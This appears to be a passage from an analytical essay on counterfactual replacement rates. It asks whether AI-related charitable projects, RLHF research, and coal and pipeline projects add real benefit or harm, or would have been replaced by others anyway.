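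Organisations that give general advice, such as 80,000 Hours and Forethought, also have to consider the combined effect of the projects their advice leads to. If it led to 300 projects that each paid developers $10 million a year, together they would bring new capabilities forward by a little over a day and a half, compared with about eight minutes for a single project.

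## Whether others would have done it anyway, and what that does to the benefit

Most of the estimates so far count every dollar a programme pays to AI companies as new money. But if a hospital didn't buy an AI system, another customer might buy the same capacity, and the developer would earn almost as much. If others would have made the same payments, though, they might also have helped the same patients.

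The replacement rate, *r*, is the share of a project that others would have supplied if the project had not gone ahead. Suppose a health programme saves 100 lives a year and pays frontier developers $10 million. At a replacement rate of 0.9, it adds only $1 million to the developers' revenue and saves only 10 people who would otherwise have died. The added revenue per additional life saved is still $100,000, the same as it would be without replacement.

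Let *B* be the good that a project appears to do and *H* the harm, each with its own replacement rate. The project's net effect is

(1 − *r*(benefit)) × *B* − (1 − *r*(harm)) × *H*

If the two rates are equal, this becomes (1 − *r*) × (*B* − *H*). A high *r* then brings the project's net effect closer to zero, but it can't turn a bad project into a good one. A supporter who dismisses the harm because others would have caused it anyway has to explain why others wouldn't have supplied the benefit.

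### Who takes the hospital's place

The rates can differ because whoever replaces the money may not replace the benefit. If a hospital cancels its subscription and a bank buys the capacity, the developer loses no revenue, but nobody checks the patients' prescriptions. The benefit can also be replaced when the money isn't. If ordinary pharmacy software, which earns frontier developers nothing, would have prevented 90 of the 100 deaths, the programme saves only 10 extra lives, while all $10 million is new revenue for the developers.

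| What would have happened without the programme | *r*(benefit) | *r*(harm) | Extra lives saved | Extra revenue for developers | Revenue per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another charity would have run most of it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| A bank would have bought most of the capacity | 0 | 0.9 | 100 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Pharmacy software would have prevented most of the deaths | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | $10 million | $1 million |

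By the earlier illustrative standard of at least one life saved for every $230,000 of new revenue, the programme is worthwhile in the first two cases and harmful in the third.

The bank example is a little too generous, because the bank would also have done something useful with the capacity. It also assumes the bank would have paid the hospital's price. In the earlier chip-market example, other users give up 833 of the 1,000 chips hospitals start using, so the replacement rate for chips is 0.83. But the price rises, so total spending on chips still grows by the full amount the hospitals add, and the replacement rate for money is 0.

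If a developer keeps its prices fixed and makes customers wait, the next customer in line pays what the hospital would have paid, so the replacement rate for money is close to 1. In 2026, Anthropic rationed use and chip rents also rose. Therefore, even if others would have used the chips anyway, AI companies might not have earned as much.

### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Safety researchers have argued about whether others would have developed RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, anyway. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help researchers with harder safety problems. In a passage that Conjecture quotes in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he wrote that as RLHF became more important commercially, it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

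A commenter answered that if this was true, Christiano's work must have been roughly neutral, since others would have developed RLHF without any interest in safety. If it was false, the work was harmful, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. Otherwise, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since somebody would have done that eventually. He thought most work in science and engineering matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner. If others would not have developed RLHF, its harm would still have to be weighed against its benefits.

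Timing does give a possible reason for the two rates to differ. Christiano said his team developed RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. Suppose, with invented dates, that safety researchers have the method from 2018, that it starts making money in late 2022, and that companies would otherwise have developed it themselves in early 2023. The safety researchers gain five years of work with it, while the companies gain a few months of sales.

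The five years are valuable only if researchers can use them. The argument against his work's impact that Christiano found most convincing is that most of the research he hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well with models like GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later ones. He had expected some of that research to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. His team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suited smaller models. If this argument is right, much of the benefit was replaceable too.

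Oliver Habryka, who thought ChatGPT had sped up AI considerably, doubted that others would so readily have caused the same harm. Almost two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By Habryka's account, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up RLHF in that time, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also recalled that people working on RLHF had told him it probably wouldn't happen without them. If they use that claim to defend the benefit of their work, they can't also say that others would have caused the harm anyway, unless the benefit and the harm differ in timing or some other relevant way.

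Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka didn't count Schulman as an independent replacement, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of teams unconnected to Christiano's.

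The same problem arises when an organisation advises many people at once. If ten charities follow the same advice and each says that the other nine would have done its project, they can't all be right about what would happen without the advice. The other nine might not have started either.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, is weak evidence about whether other methods could have replaced RLHF, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. Habryka guessed, as an outsider, that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. He considered the result unfit to sell and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were poor substitutes. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since some older models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

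Even Christiano didn't put the replacement rate at 1. He later guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The timeline-shift formula gives about the same shift for several billion dollars of extra annual spending in 2026.

### Inefficient markets and convenient arguments

Conjecture replies to Christiano that research isn't an efficient market. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then began training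 their models to do it.

The example shows that a useful idea can go unused for years, though Conjecture gives no measurements to support its claim that the delay "drastically" slowed progress. The argument is also weaker in 2026 than it was in early 2023, at least for uses that make money. With hundreds of billions of dollars in the industry, companies are much less likely to overlook a profitable idea.

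They may still overlook useful ideas with few paying customers. If they do, a charity that pursues such an idea does more good, because nobody else would have pursued it. So if Conjecture's objection is correct, others would have been less likely to produce either the benefit or the harm.

A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that early progress is clearly harmless only if others were almost certain to make it anyway and its early arrival doesn't affect what happens after they would have. The commenter imagined a button that produces several years of AI research at once and then stops all research until the world has caught up. Real advances don't come with such a pause, so investors see the results and spend more, and researchers have longer to build on them.

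Conjecture also thinks people should hold such arguments to a higher standard of proof. Making AI more capable brings money, papers and prestige, so people will find reasons for it more easily than reasons for caution. Conjecture compares these reasons to arguments for stealing, which most people would accept only in extreme circumstances, and concludes that "the case should be overwhelming".

Another commenter, who had worked on AI safety at a university centre and at DeepMind, mostly saw the opposite incentives. Safety researchers there felt uncomfortable about contributing to a dangerous technology, and their friends and colleagues respected safety work more. The commenter also objected that "others would do it anyway" is only a claim that the harm is small, so it can't justify work that has no other benefit.

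Each description of the incentives could be accurate for different people. A company that sells AI to hospitals earns more if regulators believe its sales don't affect the race, while a charity that pays for AI out of donations has less reason to want this to be true. Demanding overwhelming proof from both would stop many good projects, because nobody can prove what would have happened without them. A fairer rule is to assume that others would have produced the same share of the benefit as of the harm, until someone has specific evidence otherwise, such as the name of another funder or a waiting list for the same capacity.

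### Coal and oil

Supporters of new mines and pipelines have also argued that someone else would supply the fuel. In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management proposed to lease four tracts of federal coal in Wyoming, which would extend the lives of two mines that produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release roughly 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 6 percent of US emissions in 2008. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases was unlikely to reduce emissions, because other mines would supply the coal instead.

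Environmental groups sued, and in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, Judge Briscoe (2017) wrote for a US appeals court that the Bureau's assumption of perfect substitution was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a rational basis. The Bureau had no evidence that other mines could easily replace 230 million tons a year at a similar price. The assumption would have been irrational even with better evidence on other points, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

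One of the Bureau's main sources, a government energy forecast, included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more by 2030 and Americans used 16 percent less of it. The Bureau had also written that the replacement coal would be more expensive. It counted the Wyoming coal's low price as an advantage, yet assumed that power companies wouldn't burn less coal if prices rose. Supporters of an AI project make the same mistake if they say that it makes AI much cheaper for hospitals but doesn't lead them to buy more.

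The court didn't say how much of the coal other mines would have replaced, and it didn't cancel the leases. It told the Bureau to redo its analysis and noted that an agency may choose the more harmful option if it gives rational reasons.

Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*, did put a number on replacement. They studied a proposed pipeline that would carry oil from Canada's oil sands to the United States. If it led to more production, the world price of oil would fall slightly. Other producers would then pump less, and consumers would burn more. With *S* and *D* again as the elasticities of supply and demand, the share of each new barrel that replaces other oil is

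*S* / (*S* + *D*)

The two researchers used 0.13 for *S* and 0.2 for *D*, which gives a replacement rate of about 0.4. Each extra barrel from the oil sands would therefore raise world oil use by about 0.6 barrels. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the project, so an extra barrel from a tiny well would have the same replacement rate. A small project has a small effect, but that doesn't mean others would have replaced all of its output.

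Michael Levi objected that the result depended heavily on where on the supply curve the researchers measured *S*. Lazarus and Erickson (2014) calculated in their reply, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, that *S* would be about 0.85 at lower oil prices. The replacement rate would then be about 0.8, and the pipeline would add at most 54 million tonnes of emissions a year instead of 110 million. The estimate of added emissions falls by only half, while the estimated increase in oil use falls by about two-thirds, probably because producing oil from oil sands causes more emissions than producing the oil it replaces. Christiano's point about doing things differently applies here too, since even a fully replaced barrel changes something if the replacement isn't identical.

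The low end of the estimate for the Keystone XL pipeline was almost zero, because trains or other pipelines might have carried the same oil. Lazarus called the pipeline's effect on oil sands production "a speculative question" in an interview with Davis (2014), *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*. If other transport would have carried half of the oil, each barrel of the pipeline's capacity would add only about 0.3 barrels to world consumption.

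An AI project also has more than one possible replacement. Another charity might have set up the same hospital programme, or, if not, another customer might have bought the capacity. Suppose the other charity would have replaced half the programme, and the other customer would have bought half of the remaining capacity. The programme then has a quarter of its apparent effect on developers' revenue but keeps half of its benefit to patients, because only the other charity would have helped them. This gives supporters a reason to discount the effect on revenue more than the benefit, provided the other customer would have done less good and paid about the same price.

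### When early work still counts

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several ways the benefit of an early AI tool can disappear. Companies may have already taken the best opportunities. If a charity invests in an application, companies may invest less in it, leaving the tool no better than it would have been without the charity. As AI gets cheaper, anyone may be able to copy years of work at little cost. New systems can also make a tool useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

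Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think speeding up an application can still be worthwhile if the extra progress comes at a crucial time. Suppose a charity builds a negotiation tool three months before a company would have, and people use such tools for the next ten years. The replacement rate, measured by months of use, is about 0.98. But if two governments negotiate a treaty on AI during those three months, nobody else would have supplied the tool in time for the negotiations.

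Early work can also have lasting effects. The first users of a forecasting tool might produce records of good and bad forecasts that improve later versions, and the tool might stay ahead for years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect such a lead to last forever, but it raises the chance that the tool is ready when people need it.

One suggestion is to choose applications that the market neglects, or that AI will be slow to take over because the work needs human input or biological experiments. Even if companies would eventually build these applications, they may take a year or two to do so. Forethought thinks extra effort may bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only a few weeks or months. For example, a charity that builds another AI system for hospital billing would probably have little effect on either billing or the race.

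The case that benefit and harm have different replacement rates is most plausible for neglected tools that contribute little to AI progress, such as one that helps inspectors check whether states are keeping to a treaty. It may be years before anyone else builds such a tool, so the replacement rate for its benefit is low. The tool doesn't help anyone design a better AI model, and its harm comes mainly from ordinary payments for computing, which other customers might well have made.

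One of Forethought's suggestions could undo this advantage. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend showing that neglected applications are valuable, so that companies start investing in them. If companies do, they add to the work, and the replacement rate for the benefit becomes negative. But investors who see this success could also put more money into AI in general, which would make the rate for the harm negative too. If each dollar the charity pays AI companies leads others to pay them two more, *r*(harm) is −2 and the harm triples.

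Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also argue that others may step in when they explain why Forethought would rather speed up good applications than slow down risky ones. If someone discourages one investor or developer from pursuing a risky technology, others may take their place, whereas anyone can build a useful tool without waiting for agreement. This reasoning is consistent as long as many companies are pursuing the risky technology and few are building the useful tool, since otherwise someone else might have built the tool anyway.

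The claim that others wouldn't have built the tool anyway is harder to defend for tools that automate AI safety research, because the big developers want those too. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI do what people intend, mainly planned to hand that work over to AI systems. Someone who gives little credit to other research because AI could do it later should therefore also give less credit to today's alignment research.

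### Weighing earlier access against lost preparation time

For applications that might bring advanced AI forward, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose comparing two things. One is the expected benefit of having the application earlier. The other is how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the application and advanced AI therefore came later. In symbols, speeding up an application is worthwhile if

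*b* × *t* > *c* × *s*

where *t* is the number of days by which people get the application earlier, *b* is the value of each of those days, *s* is the timeline shift in days, and *c* is the value of each day of preparation. The largest acceptable shift is *b* × *t* / *c*.

Suppose a negotiation tool would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it were ready for one crucial treaty, and the talks are equally likely to take place on any day in the next five years. Getting the tool one day earlier then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.55 in a million, so a charity that makes it available 180 days earlier lowers that chance by about 99 in a million.

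Suppose a tool for automating safety research also arrives 180 days earlier and is ten times as valuable as the negotiation tool, so its benefit is about 986 in a million. Unlike the negotiation tool, it may speed up the research that makes AI more capable. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how large a shift each tool could cause before it stopped being worthwhile.

| Rise in the chance of catastrophe for each day of preparation lost | Largest acceptable shift, negotiation tool | Largest acceptable shift, safety-research tool | Speed-up of AI research over 180 days that would cause the shift in the previous column |
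|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99 days | 2.7 years | 550% |
| 50 in a million | 2 days | 20 days | 11% |
| 700 in a million (from Gan's model) | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 0.8% |

If the negotiation tool pays AI companies $10 million a year, those payments bring advanced AI forward by at most eight minutes, which is well within the limit even in the last row. But if the tool became a famous success and attracted as much early investment as the national health service in the earlier example, it would bring advanced AI forward by about four hours and do more harm than good under the assumption in the last row.

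The eight minutes also set a minimum for how much earlier the tool has to arrive than it otherwise would, which is about a week in the last row. This assumes that nobody else would have made any of the payments. If another group would have built the tool a week later and bought the same computing, most of the harm would disappear too, and even a shorter gain could be worthwhile.

The safety-research tool is much closer to its limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI tools can speed up research by far more than 11 percent. A tool that only checks safety experiments might add almost nothing to that speed, but a general research assistant that developers also use to train stronger models could easily add more than 0.8 percent.

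For this tool, it doesn't help to argue that others would soon have built it, because the limit in the last row would still be 0.8 percent. If they would have built it after 30 days instead of 180, safety researchers get one-sixth of the benefit, but AI research also speeds up for only one-sixth as long.
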